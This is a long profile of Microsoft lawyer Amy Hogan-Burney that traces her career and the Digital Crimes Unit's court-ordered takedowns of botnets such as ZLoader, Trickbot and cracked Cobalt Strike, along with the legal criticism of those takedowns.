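# Amy Hogan-Burney: Career from Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit to Customer Security and Trust

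## From engineering and the FBI to Microsoft

Amy Hogan-Burney is a lawyer who runs Customer Security and Trust (CST), the Microsoft division that handles the company's cybersecurity law, policy and diplomacy and includes its Digital Crimes Unit. She joined Microsoft from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) in 2013 and worked on government demands for data, then privacy law, then cybercrime, before taking over the division as a corporate vice president. She still held that title on 1 May 2026, the date of the newest article on her author page on Microsoft's policy blog.

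The Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) is a team of lawyers, investigators, engineers and analysts who work against cybercrime. The unit goes to court for the right to seize the servers and web domains that criminals use, and it gives the police evidence about the people behind them. Hogan-Burney described the unit's strategy in *The Rising Risks of Cybercrime* (2021), an episode of Afternoon Cyber Tea, the podcast that her Microsoft colleague Ann Johnson hosts. The unit also gives its findings to Microsoft's product teams, who use them to fix weaknesses, and warns customers whom criminals have targeted.

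Many of its cases concern botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control remotely without the owners' knowledge. The criminals may use these computers to send spam, steal passwords or install more malware. They send instructions through command-and-control infrastructure, the servers and domain names that the infected machines contact. This infrastructure is a botnet's weak point. Nobody can clean 100,000 private computers one at a time, but those computers may all depend on a few hundred servers. Shutting down the servers cuts the criminals off from the machines, at least until they set up new servers, since the machines remain infected. Clubic's *Microsoft dévoile comment l'IA révolutionne la lutte mondiale contre la cybercriminalité* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Microsoft and Europol, the EU's police agency, disabled more than 200 command-and-control servers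 behind two malicious programs, StealC and Amadey. Over two weeks in May, the two programs were linked to more than 140,000 infected computers, or roughly 700 for every server.

### Patent law, nuclear fuel and the FBI

Hogan-Burney has a bachelor's degree in biomedical engineering and a law degree, both from the Catholic University of America in Washington, according to the biography on Warsaw Security Forum's speaker page, *Amy Hogan-Burney*. She gives the fullest account of what came next in a second conversation with Johnson, Afternoon Cyber Tea's *How Microsoft Is Redefining Global Cyber Defense* (2025). "I'm in cybersecurity by accident," she said. She had gone to law school to become a patent attorney, and her first job was in patent law, but she found it boring and solitary.

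She became a law clerk, which she says is what lawyers do when they don't know what to do. Law clerks research cases and help judges with opinions. She clerked first at the Superior Court of the District of Columbia, the city's local trial court, and then at the US Court of Federal Claims, which hears suits for money against the federal government. There she worked on cases about spent nuclear fuel. Power companies bring most such cases, seeking damages because the Department of Energy contracted to collect their used reactor fuel but never did.

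The fuel cases got her into the FBI, which planned to assign her to weapons of mass destruction because she knew a lot about nuclear fuel. But a first full security clearance takes about a year, and by the time she arrived the job was gone, for reasons she did not explain.

In the 2021 interview, Hogan-Burney said she had been an attorney in the FBI's National Security Law Branch, whose lawyers advise on national security investigations. She started in policy, then worked on "special collections of information across the intelligence community", which suggests intelligence gathering that involved other agencies, though she gave no details and joked that the Bureau wipes the memories of people who leave. She also worked on terrorist financing and on online undercover operations, in which investigators conceal their identities on the internet. Her last FBI job was in cyber. The branch has since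 added "Cyber" to its name, which she took as a sign of where governments had shifted their attention.

This account is hard to check because it is one person's recollection, told to a colleague, of mostly secret work. But it makes her later career look less accidental than she claims. Terrorist-financing investigators and online undercover officers spend much of their time working out who is behind an account or a payment, and the DCU has to do the same before it can give the police a name. Hogan-Burney called the unit a "natural fit" for her experience in government and privacy.

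Her time at the Justice Department is the least clear part of her career before Microsoft. In 2025 she said that she had rotated through many jobs, including "a job at DOJ that involved cyber", which started her path in cyber work. She did not name the office, her title or the year. The Warsaw Security Forum biography lists her as an attorney at the "U.S. Department of Justice, Federal Bureau of Investigation", which could mean one employer or two, since the FBI is part of the department. Judging by her account, she probably took a temporary assignment elsewhere in the department during her FBI years, because she includes the job among her rotations after the weapons post fell through. She did not mention it when she listed her FBI jobs in 2021.

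### Answering governments' demands for data

Hogan-Burney said in 2021 that she had no plans to leave the FBI until a job working on compliance with legal demands for data opened at Microsoft. The FBI's director, Robert Mueller, was leaving in 2013, and that seemed the time to move if she was ever going to. She applied only to Microsoft and ended up near its headquarters in Redmond, Washington.

The job was with the Law Enforcement and National Security team (LENS), which handles government requests like those the FBI sends. She started in 2013, an awkward year to join. That summer, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, and some readers concluded that technology companies had given the US government direct access to customers' messages. Microsoft denies giving such access in *Our practices*, a set of questions and answers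 about government requests. The page includes figures from 2022 and 2023, well after her time on the team, but it is a good guide to how the team handles requests.

A government request must be an official, signed document that follows local law and identifies specific accounts. The kind of document Microsoft will accept depends on the data sought. A subpoena is enough for "noncontent" data, such as a customer's name, email address, billing details and record of internet connections. In the United States, investigators can often issue a subpoena without a judge's approval. Microsoft requires a warrant or court order for content, which is what people write or store, such as the text of an email or a photograph in an online folder. This requirement follows *United States v. Warshak*, in which a federal appeals court held that people can reasonably expect their emails to stay private.

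Compliance staff then check the document. They may reject it because the agency lacks jurisdiction, a signature is missing, a date is wrong, or the request is too broad. If only part of the request is objectionable, they can try to narrow it. When the data belongs to a business or public body that uses Microsoft's services, the company tries to send the government to that customer, reasoning that investigators would have gone there before the files moved to Microsoft's servers. As a last resort, it can ask a court to change or cancel the order. If none of this applies, Microsoft hands over the data the order specifies. It tells the customer beforehand, unless the law forbids it or there is a special reason not to, such as danger to a child.

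Redirecting law enforcement to the customer can keep Microsoft from having to disclose data itself. In the first half of 2023, Microsoft received 172 law enforcement requests about business cloud customers. It disclosed nothing in 107 cases, because it rejected the request, the agency withdrew it or went to the customer, or there was no data. It had to disclose something in the other 65, including content in 28.

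In emergencies where someone may die or suffer serious injury, Microsoft can disclose limited data without the usual order if it receives a signed written request explaining the danger and how the data would help. Bass (2015), in *The Case That Has Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Agreeing for Once*, reported that after the January 2015 attack on the newspaper Charlie Hebdo in Paris, the FBI sent a fax before dawn asking for the contents of the two killers' email accounts. The emails were on their way 45 minutes later.

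In Hogan-Burney's years, Microsoft received roughly 170 to 200 requests a day from law enforcement agencies around the world. The agencies made 72,279 requests in 2013 and 65,496 in 2014, according to Microsoft's *When transparency alone isn't enough*, a summary of its twice-yearly report. They made 74,311 in 2015 and 61,409 in 2016, according to figures Microsoft published in 2017. Five countries (France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States) made 70 percent of the requests in the second half of 2014. Only 3 percent of the data that Microsoft disclosed was content.

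Rejections on legal grounds rose from 2,105 in 2013 to 4,379 in 2014, or from about 3 percent of requests to nearly 7 percent. Stricter checking or sloppier requests could each explain the increase, and the totals don't show which occurred. They therefore can't show whether Hogan-Burney, who had recently arrived from the FBI, or anyone else on the team was responsible.

The public learns much less about national security demands, a separate category, because companies publish the numbers only in broad ranges. For the first half of 2016, Microsoft reported between 0 and 499 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the US law on spying for intelligence purposes. Those orders affected at least 12,000 accounts, an average of at least 24 per order. Microsoft had first reported 1,000 to 1,499 orders but soon corrected the figure. It also received fewer than 500 National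 Security Letters, which the FBI can use to demand certain records without going to a judge and usually to forbid the company to mention the demand. Microsoft received one such letter in 2014 but could not publish it until 2017, after Congress had made the FBI review its old secrecy orders.

Two disputes from this period went to court. Around the start of 2014, Microsoft refused to give the Justice Department a suspected drug trafficker's emails, which it kept in a data centre in Dublin, as Bass reported. The case raised the question of whether an American warrant could cover data stored abroad. Congress answered it in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires US providers to hand over data they control wherever they keep it. In April 2016 Microsoft also sued the Justice Department for the right to tell customers when the government reads their email, and its president, Brad Smith, complained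 that secrecy orders had become "too routine", according to The Intercept's *Microsoft Says U.S. Is Abusing Secret Warrants* (2016). Microsoft dropped the case the next year, when the department adopted tighter rules, but 28 percent of US legal demands to Microsoft still came with secrecy orders in the second half of 2022.

Both fights were Microsoft's and should not be listed among Hogan-Burney's cases. She described her job as compliance. But compliance staff see how often secrecy orders arrive and what they look like, and a company needs that information before it can call the orders routine.

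### Privacy compliance before the GDPR

She then spent 18 months in privacy compliance in the run-up to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. She told Johnson in 2025 that she had known nothing about privacy and was not "the ideal compliance lawyer, either". She said yes when somebody asked her to do it, and she advises people at the start of their careers to do the same.

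The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in April 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground for each use of personal data. It must keep records of those uses, assess the risky ones in advance and report most data breaches to a regulator within 72 hours of discovery. People can ask for a copy of their data, and in many cases can have it deleted or moved to another service. The largest fines are 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Microsoft had to prepare for two sets of duties, because the regulation distinguishes between companies that decide how to use personal data and companies that handle it on a customer's instructions. Microsoft does the first with the data of people who have, for example, an Outlook.com account, and the second with its business customers'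 data.

Much of this work involves engineering as well as law. A company can't delete a person's data on request unless it knows every system that holds a copy, so its lawyers have to go through the products with the people who build them. Hogan-Burney didn't describe her daily tasks in the interview, but she said no other job had taught her more about Microsoft's engineering business.

### What the biographies and interviews leave undated

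The published biographies agree with the interviews on the order of her Microsoft posts, but each biography covers a different part of her life. The shortest, *Amy Hogan-Burney* on the national security law site Lawfare, begins at Microsoft. The one from Warsaw adds her degrees and the FBI, but nothing between them. The patent job and the clerkships come from the 2025 interview, and the list of FBI assignments comes from the 2021 interview. The biographies describe her as leading the privacy team, while in 2025 she spoke only of "working in privacy compliance". She was probably being modest, since Johnson had also introduced her as the team's leader in 2021.

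Fortra's *Amy Hogan-Burney* mistakenly labels her a "Former Team Member" of Cobalt Strike, a tool the security company sells for simulating attacks. The biography under the label is the same as the Warsaw one and doesn't mention such a job. She had written an article for the site's blog, and the label most likely comes from a template for authors.

The only firm date before her time at the DCU is 2013, when she moved to Microsoft, and the month is not given. The biographies and interviews don't give the years of her degrees, patent job, clerkships, arrival at the FBI or work for the Justice Department. Counting back 18 months from May 2018 puts her move to the privacy post in roughly late 2016. If she went there directly from LENS, she had spent about three years on data demands. The sources also don't give the date she took over the DCU, but she was its general manager by November 2021.

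## How the Digital Crimes Unit uses lawsuits to seize criminal infrastructure

Microsoft has no authority of its own to seize other people's servers, and American hosting companies want a court order before they will cut off a criminal's server. The Digital Crimes Unit therefore files lawsuits asking judges to let Microsoft seize or disable the infrastructure behind a cybercrime, which is called a civil takedown. Microsoft won such orders in 24 cases between 2010 and May 2022 and took more than 16,000 domains, according to *How to Fight Foreign Hackers With Civil Litigation* (Dwyer, Peretti and Skahill, 2022).

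Hogan-Burney explained and defended the procedure in *Cybercrime Disruption through Civil Litigation and Equitable Remedies* (2023), a Lawfare article she wrote with George Ramsey, a litigator who specialises in cybercrime. By then she led Cybersecurity Policy and Protection, the larger Microsoft group that includes the DCU. The article replied to *Why Current Botnet Takedown Jurisprudence Should Not Be Replicated* (2021), in which Lubin and Marinotti, two Indiana University law professors, attacked the practice.

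### From the first map to the final judgment

The work starts with a list of the criminals' command-and-control servers and domains. The hard part is deciding when the list is complete enough. If it misses a few servers, the operators may be able to use them to send new instructions to the infected computers, and the takedown fails. But the theft continues while the mapping goes on. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say Microsoft waits until it has a reasonable chance of doing real damage, then files suit as fast as it can.

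Before filing, Microsoft checks for conflicts with governments and other companies. The police may be watching the same server, for example, or a researcher may be studying the botnet from inside. Outside security experts review the evidence and the technical plan. Microsoft also contacts the owners of legitimate websites that the criminals have broken into, and some of them help in the background. Microsoft coordinates some operations with governments but, the two authors say, doesn't take direction from them.

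Microsoft could instead give its evidence to prosecutors and wait. The Justice Department runs similar takedowns, but Dwyer and colleagues, two of whom used to work there, say it lacks the resources to run enough of them. As Lubin and Marinotti noted, the department could get injunctions against botnets in 2021 only for fraud or illegal wiretapping, while Microsoft could sue on many more grounds. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say Microsoft sues because victims need relief now. A civil court can't send anyone to prison, so Microsoft also refers cases to the police for criminal investigation.

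Microsoft usually doesn't know whom it is suing, so it names the defendants as "John Does." It can file in any federal district where it has found victims, and it most often chooses the Eastern District of Virginia, partly because Verisign, the registry for all .com and .net domains, is based there. Microsoft asks the court to seal the case and issue a temporary restraining order ex parte, meaning before the other side has been notified or heard. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this in emergencies. Richard Boscovich, the former prosecutor who leads the DCU's litigation, explained in an interview on Microsoft's website that if the criminals get notice, "they'll just move everything off the domain."

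The order directs the registries to point the criminals' domains at a sinkhole, a server that Microsoft runs. The infected computers keep trying to connect to those domains but now reach Microsoft's server. Microsoft records where the connections come from and passes the information to internet providers so they can help the owners clean their machines.

Secrecy ends soon after the seizure. In the StealC and Amadey case of 2026, Microsoft filed its papers in Miami on 10 June and got its restraining order the next day. It published a notice to the defendants on 24 June, and on 7 July the court granted a preliminary injunction, which lasts while the case runs. These dates come from Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the web page that served as the notice. The defendants had 21 days to answer. Microsoft also sends papers to the email addresses criminals used to register their domains, and translates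 them if it knows the defendants' language.

The lawsuit also lets Microsoft investigate. Courts have allowed it six months of discovery, during which it can subpoena email services, hosting companies and payment firms for information that might identify a John Doe. Prosecutors use much the same method.

Most defendants never reply, and Rule 55 then lets the court enter a default judgment for Microsoft without a trial. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York entered one against the operators of Necurs, a botnet that had infected more than nine million computers. The court issued the restraining order in March 2020. The final judgment, in September 2021, gave Microsoft permanent ownership of a seized domain and required registries to block others for 25 months.

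By then the criminals may have registered new domains, and going back to the judge each time is slow. One court had to issue four extra injunctions against Phosphorus, an Iranian hacking group, before it appointed a special master, who can approve further seizures. Boscovich says a special master can hear Microsoft by phone within 24 to 48 hours.

The DCU can also act without going to court. If malware contains Microsoft's programming interfaces, the unit sends the hosting company a copyright notice, as film studios do for pirated movies. The legal basis for these notices is weaker than Boscovich suggested. He said that *Google v. Oracle* had established in 2021 that such interfaces are copyrightable, but the Supreme Court only assumed this for the sake of argument and ruled for Google on other grounds.

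### Why Microsoft has a right to sue

Microsoft can sue even though the infected computers belong to its customers, mainly because of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. The Act lets anyone who suffers "damage or loss" from unauthorised access bring a civil case, and it counts the cost of responding to an attack as a loss. Courts have repeatedly accepted that the money Microsoft spends helping customers recover and strengthening its products meets this requirement.

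Trademark law gives the unit a second legal basis for seizures, because criminals put Microsoft's name on fake login pages and malicious files. In the Necurs case, Microsoft went further and argued that the malware changed Windows so deeply that the result was a counterfeit still labeled Windows, and the judge agreed. The theory sounds strained, but it is useful because courts have taken domains from trademark infringers since the early days of the web.

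Microsoft adds older claims from state common law. Trespass to chattels means interfering with somebody's movable property, and conversion means treating it as your own. Unjust enrichment means keeping a gain that in fairness belongs to someone else. Boscovich likewise compared registering a domain to leasing property, and courts already had precedents for taking property from people who use it for crime. Hiller, a professor of business law, credited Microsoft's suits with creating the legal precedent for suing botnet operators.

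The DCU's legal claims are still changing. StealC and Amadey had different developers but shared infrastructure, so in 2026 Microsoft used the federal racketeering law to treat everyone involved as part of one conspiracy, according to *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the DCU's list of its cases.

### ZLoader, April 2022

ZLoader began as malware that stole bank logins. The gang behind it later rented it out to deliver ransomware, including Ryuk, which criminals often used against hospitals. In *Notorious cybercrime gang's botnet disrupted*, Hogan-Burney (2022) announced on 13 April 2022 that a federal court in northern Georgia had let Microsoft take over 65 domains that the gang used to control its botnet. Microsoft redirected the domains to a sinkhole, a server under its own control.

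Seizing those 65 domains wasn't enough, because ZLoader also contained a domain-generating algorithm, a formula that produces a long list of web addresses. If an infected computer loses contact with its usual servers, it can try the addresses on the list, and the gang needs to register only one of them to regain control. But defenders can get the same list by running the malware in a laboratory. The court let Microsoft take 319 generated domains that were already registered, and Microsoft worked with Verisign to block future registrations.

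The DCU led the investigation with the security companies ESET, Palo Alto Networks and Lumen (through Lumen's Black Lotus Labs). Data to strengthen the legal case came from groups that banks and health organisations use to share information about threats. The groups were probably useful because a judge has to consider harm to the public as well as to Microsoft.

Hogan-Burney also named Denis Malikov, of Simferopol in Crimea, as one of the people behind a component that the gang used to distribute ransomware. She wrote that Microsoft wanted to show that criminals couldn't hide behind the internet's anonymity. Naming people has gone wrong before. In the Kelihos botnet case, Microsoft named a Russian programmer, Andrey Sabelnikov, as a defendant and later settled with him. Microsoft published a joint statement saying he had written code used in the botnet but did not operate it. The accusation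 against Malikov was narrower from the start, since it concerned only a component. Microsoft said it had referred the ZLoader case to the police. Its case list mentions arrests or prison sentences in some other cases, but none for ZLoader.

Hogan-Burney expected the gang to try to come back. According to The Record's *Microsoft uses court order to disrupt ZLoader botnet*, ESET pointed out that ZLoader was still available on underground forums, so the seizure could cripple existing botnets but not stop someone from building another. The malware returned in September 2023, according to *Technical Analysis of Zloader Updates* (2025) by the security company Zscaler. Zscaler calls the gap almost two years, though it was about 17 months from the takedown. Zscaler found stronger encryption and an updated domain-generating algorithm in the first new versions.

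By September 2025 the developers had dropped the algorithm, which they had rarely used, and had found better ways to disguise the malware's traffic. Attackers now use ZLoader against a small number of organisations, mainly to get into their networks before a ransomware attack. The takedown probably gave well over a year of relief, and the mass infections have not resumed. But nobody has shown that the lawsuit caused attackers to choose fewer victims more carefully, and those victims may be worse off than someone whose bank password is stolen.

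### Lubin and Marinotti's objections

Lubin and Marinotti were writing about a Senate bill that would have given prosecutors similar powers against botnets, and they thought Congress was about to copy a bad model. Injunctions come from equity, the branch of law in which judges order people to do or stop doing something instead of awarding money. A temporary order is supposed to keep things as they are until a trial. Lubin and Marinotti argued that Microsoft abuses this remedy by using it to get everything it wants at the start, with no real interest in a trial. They also suspected that the urgency was sometimes "manufactured".

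Hogan-Burney and Ramsey answer that equity exists to let judges deal with situations nobody foresaw. Trademark owners have also long obtained injunctions over domains. On the use of injunctions as such, they have the better argument. A botnet that Microsoft has watched for months is still stealing from people when Microsoft files suit, and warning the operators would make the order useless. A case can also be legitimate without a trial, since many ordinary lawsuits end in default.

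One legal problem is that Rule 65 orders bind only the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and a domain registry is none of these. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, raised this in 2014. In the Necurs judgment, the court dealt with this by relying on the registries' agreement and on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to make their decisions effective.

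Lubin and Marinotti's second complaint was that nobody contests these cases, so Microsoft makes an initial showing, gets its order and wins by default. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey insist that the cases are "fully litigated": Microsoft submits sworn evidence, judges question its witnesses, and the company spends months trying to find the defendants. The Necurs judgment supports part of this, since Microsoft pursued the case to the end and the court granted its motion only in part, on five claims. But Hogan-Burney and Ramsey go too far when they call defendants "participants" because Microsoft has emailed them, as a defendant who ignores an email hasn't challenged Microsoft's evidence.

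Defendants can contest these suits but rarely do. In Google's suit over the Glupteba botnet, two Russians persuaded the judge to set aside a default, as SDNY Blog reported, but lost after failing to cooperate with discovery.

The professors also doubted that judges have the technical knowledge to check a list of internet addresses, especially after hearing only one side. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey reply that federal judges handle patents on cancer drugs, artificial intelligence and nuclear physics. This is their least convincing answer, because each side in a patent trial hires experts to find mistakes in the other's case, and a judge in an ex parte hearing has no such help. The Miami judge in the StealC and Amadey case granted the restraining order a day after Microsoft filed, although the application was so long that Microsoft needed permission to exceed the page limit. Dwyer and colleagues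 suggest that special masters who know about cybercrime could help, but in the Phosphorus case the court appointed one only at the end.

Lubin and Marinotti cited the bonds as evidence that judges don't grasp the risks. Rule 65 requires a plaintiff to post a bond to compensate a party whom the court has wrongly restrained. In Microsoft's botnet cases the bonds were between $50,000 and $250,000, which they called "absurdly low". Hogan-Burney and Ramsey say that a bond should reflect the cost to the restrained party, and that these sums are ample for infrastructure used only for crime. That is a good answer for cases like ZLoader's generated domains, which had no innocent users. It fails when criminals share a service with the public, and Microsoft has previously made the mistake of treating a shared service as if only criminals used it.

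### The No-IP outage

In June 2014, while Hogan-Burney was still working on data demands, the DCU acted against the malware families Bladabindi and Jenxcus. Their operators used No-IP, a company that gives devices a fixed web name even when their internet address changes. Customers use these names to reach a home computer or run a small website. Boscovich (2014), in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, accused No-IP of doing too little about abuse, and Microsoft made the company a defendant in *Microsoft v. Al Mutairi*.

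A federal judge in Nevada gave Microsoft control of 23 No-IP domains without hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to block the malicious names under those domains and pass the other traffic through, but its servers couldn't handle the traffic. Nearly 5 million names stopped working and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014). EFF put the number of botnet names at just over 18,000, so the order disabled roughly 280 legitimate names for each malicious one. Even a $250,000 bond would have come to about 14 cents for each affected site or device, and the customers couldn't have claimed on it because they weren't parties to the case.

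The outage began on 30 June. Microsoft returned 22 of the domains on 2 July and the last on 3 July, and service took up to another day to recover. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey call this "a brief period of outage" and blame the technical work, not the legal procedure. But the two are hard to separate, because No-IP knew how much traffic it handled and could have warned the judge if it had been told about the hearing. EFF accepted that there might be a reason to hide the case from the botnet operators, but saw none for hiding it from No-IP. No-IP says an email to its abuse team would have been enough.

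Hogan-Burney and Ramsey explain the secrecy by saying that No-IP "seemed to have crossed the line into complicit action" with the criminals. This contradicts Microsoft's settlement. On 9 July 2014, Microsoft added a statement to Boscovich's post saying it was confident that No-IP "was not knowingly involved". The 2023 article offers no evidence for reversing that position, so its reply on this case fails.

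They are more persuasive about what changed afterwards. Microsoft now talks to infrastructure providers before it acts, except when a new provider appears in the middle of a fast-moving operation. This is most of what EFF asked for, and it makes another case like No-IP less likely. But it is Microsoft's own policy, so another company bringing a takedown wouldn't have to follow it.

### A court for takedowns

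Lubin and Marinotti wanted Congress to write rules for these cases. Judges would have to consider the botnet's size, the results of earlier takedowns and the danger to innocent users. Independent experts could advise the court, hosting companies could speak for their customers, and whoever carried out a takedown would report on how well it worked. Hogan-Burney and Ramsey agree that better international institutions would be valuable, but say that victims can't wait years for them. That is a fair reason not to stop takedowns in the meantime, but it isn't a reason to reject smaller reforms, such as letting an expert question Microsoft's evidence, which wouldn't require a new international body.

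Sezaneh Seymour, a fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wants more takedowns but agrees that the law is poorly suited to them. In *Civil Takedowns* (CSIS, 2026), Seymour argues that courts are improvising with rules made for commercial disputes. Companies can't predict what evidence a judge will want, and they pay for the investigation and lawyers themselves although the public gets much of the benefit. As a result, only a few rich companies attempt takedowns.

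Seymour proposes that Congress create a specialised court modelled on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance. Article I of the Constitution allows tribunals with a narrow remit and their own procedures. The new court could require less evidence for a quick, reversible order than for a permanent seizure. Until such a court exists, standard evidence forms and model court orders would save time.

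Such a court would largely answer the complaint about expertise. It wouldn't by itself ensure that someone argued the other side, since the surveillance court also usually hears only the government. Lubin and Marinotti had cited the same court for a different reason, its power to call in outside experts, and a takedown court would need that power too. The need would be greater if Seymour's plan worked and smaller companies began bringing cases, because few of them could handle No-IP's billions of daily queries any better than Microsoft did.

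## Her cases at the Digital Crimes Unit and what they achieved

Hogan-Burney was general manager of the Digital Crimes Unit (DCU) by March 2020, when she spoke to The New York Times about the Necurs botnet, according to Goldstein Report's *Microsoft and Partners Disrupt World's Largest Online Criminal Network*. If she came straight from privacy compliance, she took over in the two years before that.

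She moved up to lead Cybersecurity Policy and Protection (CPP) in the middle of 2023. She still had the DCU title in April, when she wrote *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (Hogan-Burney, 2023). *Inside the fight against hackers who disrupted hospitals and jeopardized lives*, a Microsoft feature about the unit, described her that summer as both general manager of CPP and the DCU's leader, so she probably stayed close to the unit's cases for a while. Steven Masada had the general manager's job by October 2024.

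Microsoft's *The Digital Crimes Unit*, a dated list of blog posts, includes five announcements under Hogan-Burney's name between July 2021 and December 2023. Tom Burt, who then ran Customer Security and Trust, signed most of the others from her time in charge. Signing an announcement does not mean she litigated the case. Boscovich, who devised the unit's legal strategy against malware, had led 27 operations by 2023, and the unit's investigators and engineers did the technical work.

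### Disrupt, deter, strengthen, communicate

Hogan-Burney said on Afternoon Cyber Tea in 2021 that the unit had once felt "very overwhelmed" by the amount of cybercrime. It settled on four aims so it could concentrate on work that would have an effect.

The first aim is to disrupt crime, so the unit looks for infrastructure that several kinds of crime depend on and finds a legal way to take it down. To deter criminals, it tries to identify the people responsible and sends the evidence to the police as a criminal referral. Hogan-Burney thought this made the unit unusual. She said its staff could spend their whole lives taking down servers and it wouldn't be enough without law enforcement.

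The unit also aims to strengthen Microsoft's products by passing what it learns to the teams that build them. Hogan-Burney gave the example of forwarding rules, which send copies of a person's email to another address. When many accounts at one company forward their mail to the same outside address, a criminal is almost always reading it, so Microsoft now stops such forwarding. The unit's last aim is to communicate with customers, which includes teaching them about threats and telling them when criminals have targeted them. She urged customers to check the message centre where Microsoft posts these warnings.

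### Trickbot, October 2020

Trickbot appeared in 2016 as malware for stealing bank logins, and its operators later used it to deliver ransomware such as Ryuk. *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reported Microsoft's legal action against Trickbot, which had by then infected more than a million computers. Microsoft announced the action on 12 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, because it feared that criminals would use the botnet to disrupt the vote.

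Microsoft began with a list of 69 Trickbot servers and disabled 62 within about a week. The other seven were infected household or office devices, such as routers, which are harder to disconnect without cutting off their owners. Trickbot's operators tried to add 59 new servers, and Microsoft went back to court and disabled 58 of them. In total, it disabled 120 of 128 servers, or 94 percent, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). In one case, a hosting provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft. Other writers have since repeated the 94 percent figure, although Burt, who wrote the update, warned against "potentially misleading simplified snapshots".

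The US military was also attacking Trickbot. From 22 September, Cyber Command apparently sent false settings to the infected computers to cut them off from Trickbot's control servers. The operators recovered from the first attempt within a day, according to *Trickbot down, but is it out?* (2020) by Intel 471, a security company that tracks criminal groups. The overlap makes it hard to say how much Microsoft achieved alone, but Intel 471 attributed much of the damage after 12 October to Microsoft and by 6 November couldn't find any working Trickbot control servers.

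Microsoft wanted to keep the botnet weak until the election on 3 November, and it did. But it overstates the result when it credits the operation with preventing ransomware attacks on voting systems, because it offers no evidence that the gang was planning any.

A new version of Trickbot was in circulation by 9 November. The gang had switched to another program, BazarLoader, and Ryuk attacks continued. Over the next 11 months the security company Check Point counted more than 140,000 new Trickbot victims in 149 countries. Check Point researchers Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues reported that Trickbot was the most common malware in May, June and September 2021. In November 2021 machines still infected with Trickbot began installing Emotet, which helped to revive a botnet that police had shut down that January with support from the DCU.

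Hogan-Burney said that month that her staff called Trickbot their "advanced persistent disruption", a pun on "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for skilled hackers who stay inside a network for a long time. She said they were still taking down its servers and looking for a chance to do "a full takedown".

Trickbot's own operators shut it down on 24 February 2022. The Record's *TrickBot gang shuts down botnet after months of inactivity* (2022) reported that security software had become good at detecting the malware and that the Conti ransomware gang had hired several of Trickbot's leading members. The United States had detained two of Trickbot's programmers in 2021, but not its leaders. Years of pressure from Microsoft and others may have helped make the malware less attractive, but the people behind it kept working. Intel 471's *Something strange is going on with Trickbot*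 noted that Conti attacks continued while Trickbot faded.

### One complaint and 17 lookalike domains

Hogan-Burney called a much smaller case one of the unit's most interesting. It began in 2021 when one customer complained about business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier to get a payment.

The criminals had broken into an Office 365 account and found a real email about a payment problem. They then wrote to the recipient from a domain that differed from the genuine one by a single letter, reusing the sender's name and the subject line. They claimed that the chief financial officer had put a hold on the account and that payment was urgent. Domains like this are called homoglyphs because they use characters that look alike, such as a zero in place of the letter O.

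The unit traced 17 more malicious domains to the group, which it believed was part of a network in West Africa. Most of the targets were small North American businesses. On 16 July 2021 a federal judge in Virginia ordered the registrars to disable the domains. Microsoft's *Fighting an emerging cybercrime trend*, which Hogan-Burney signed, explained that the company needed the order because criminals it removes from its own services often move to another company's. The order stopped the group from transferring these domains to a new provider.

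By November the unit was using the lawsuit to get information about the suspects and planned to refer them to the police. The outcome is unknown. Microsoft's list of major cases doesn't include this case, though it mentions arrests in some others. The 17 domains led investigators to more domains, which Microsoft removed from its own services or asked other companies to take down. But Hogan-Burney thought the method was too slow. She wanted "a systematic way" to remove every malicious domain the unit could identify.

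### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who has already broken into a network. Criminals steal and alter older versions, known as "cracked" copies, and use them to control victims' machines and install ransomware. In 2021, hackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's public health service and took over more than 80 percent of its computer system.

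That year, DCU investigator Jason Lyons proposed that the unit go after this tool, which many gangs shared, instead of fighting one botnet at a time. The idea fit Hogan-Burney's concern that cybercrime as a service, the sale or rental of ready-made criminal tools, let people with little technical knowledge carry out attacks.

Cobalt Strike also had legitimate users, which made the case difficult. Rodel Finones, an engineer in the unit, built a crawler that connected to every Cobalt Strike control server it could reach, first on Microsoft's cloud and then across the internet. Every copy sold has a licence number, or watermark, and investigators listed the watermarks that turned up in attacks. Fortra, which owns Cobalt Strike, was wary at first and refused to sell Microsoft a copy. It joined the investigation in early 2023 with a list of more than 200 illegitimate watermarks, which it had linked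 to 3,500 servers.

Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, the health sector's threat-sharing group, sued 16 unnamed defendants in New York. Boscovich used the racketeering law against several criminal groups for the first time that year, three years before the StealC case. On 31 March 2023 the court let the plaintiffs disrupt the criminals' servers. The order also covered servers the criminals had yet to set up, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023).

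In her announcement, *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (Microsoft, 2023), Hogan-Burney linked the cracked copies to more than 68 ransomware attacks on health organisations in over 19 countries. She wrote that the action was "not one and done" and expected the criminals to try again.

By that summer Microsoft had redirected 153 domains to its own servers and asked hosting companies to take down more than 1,900 internet addresses. The number of cracked servers it detected each day, nearly a thousand at the start, had fallen by 25 percent worldwide and by half in the United States. The worldwide drop was smaller because criminals were moving their servers to China and Russia, where hosting companies are less likely to respond to an American copyright notice.

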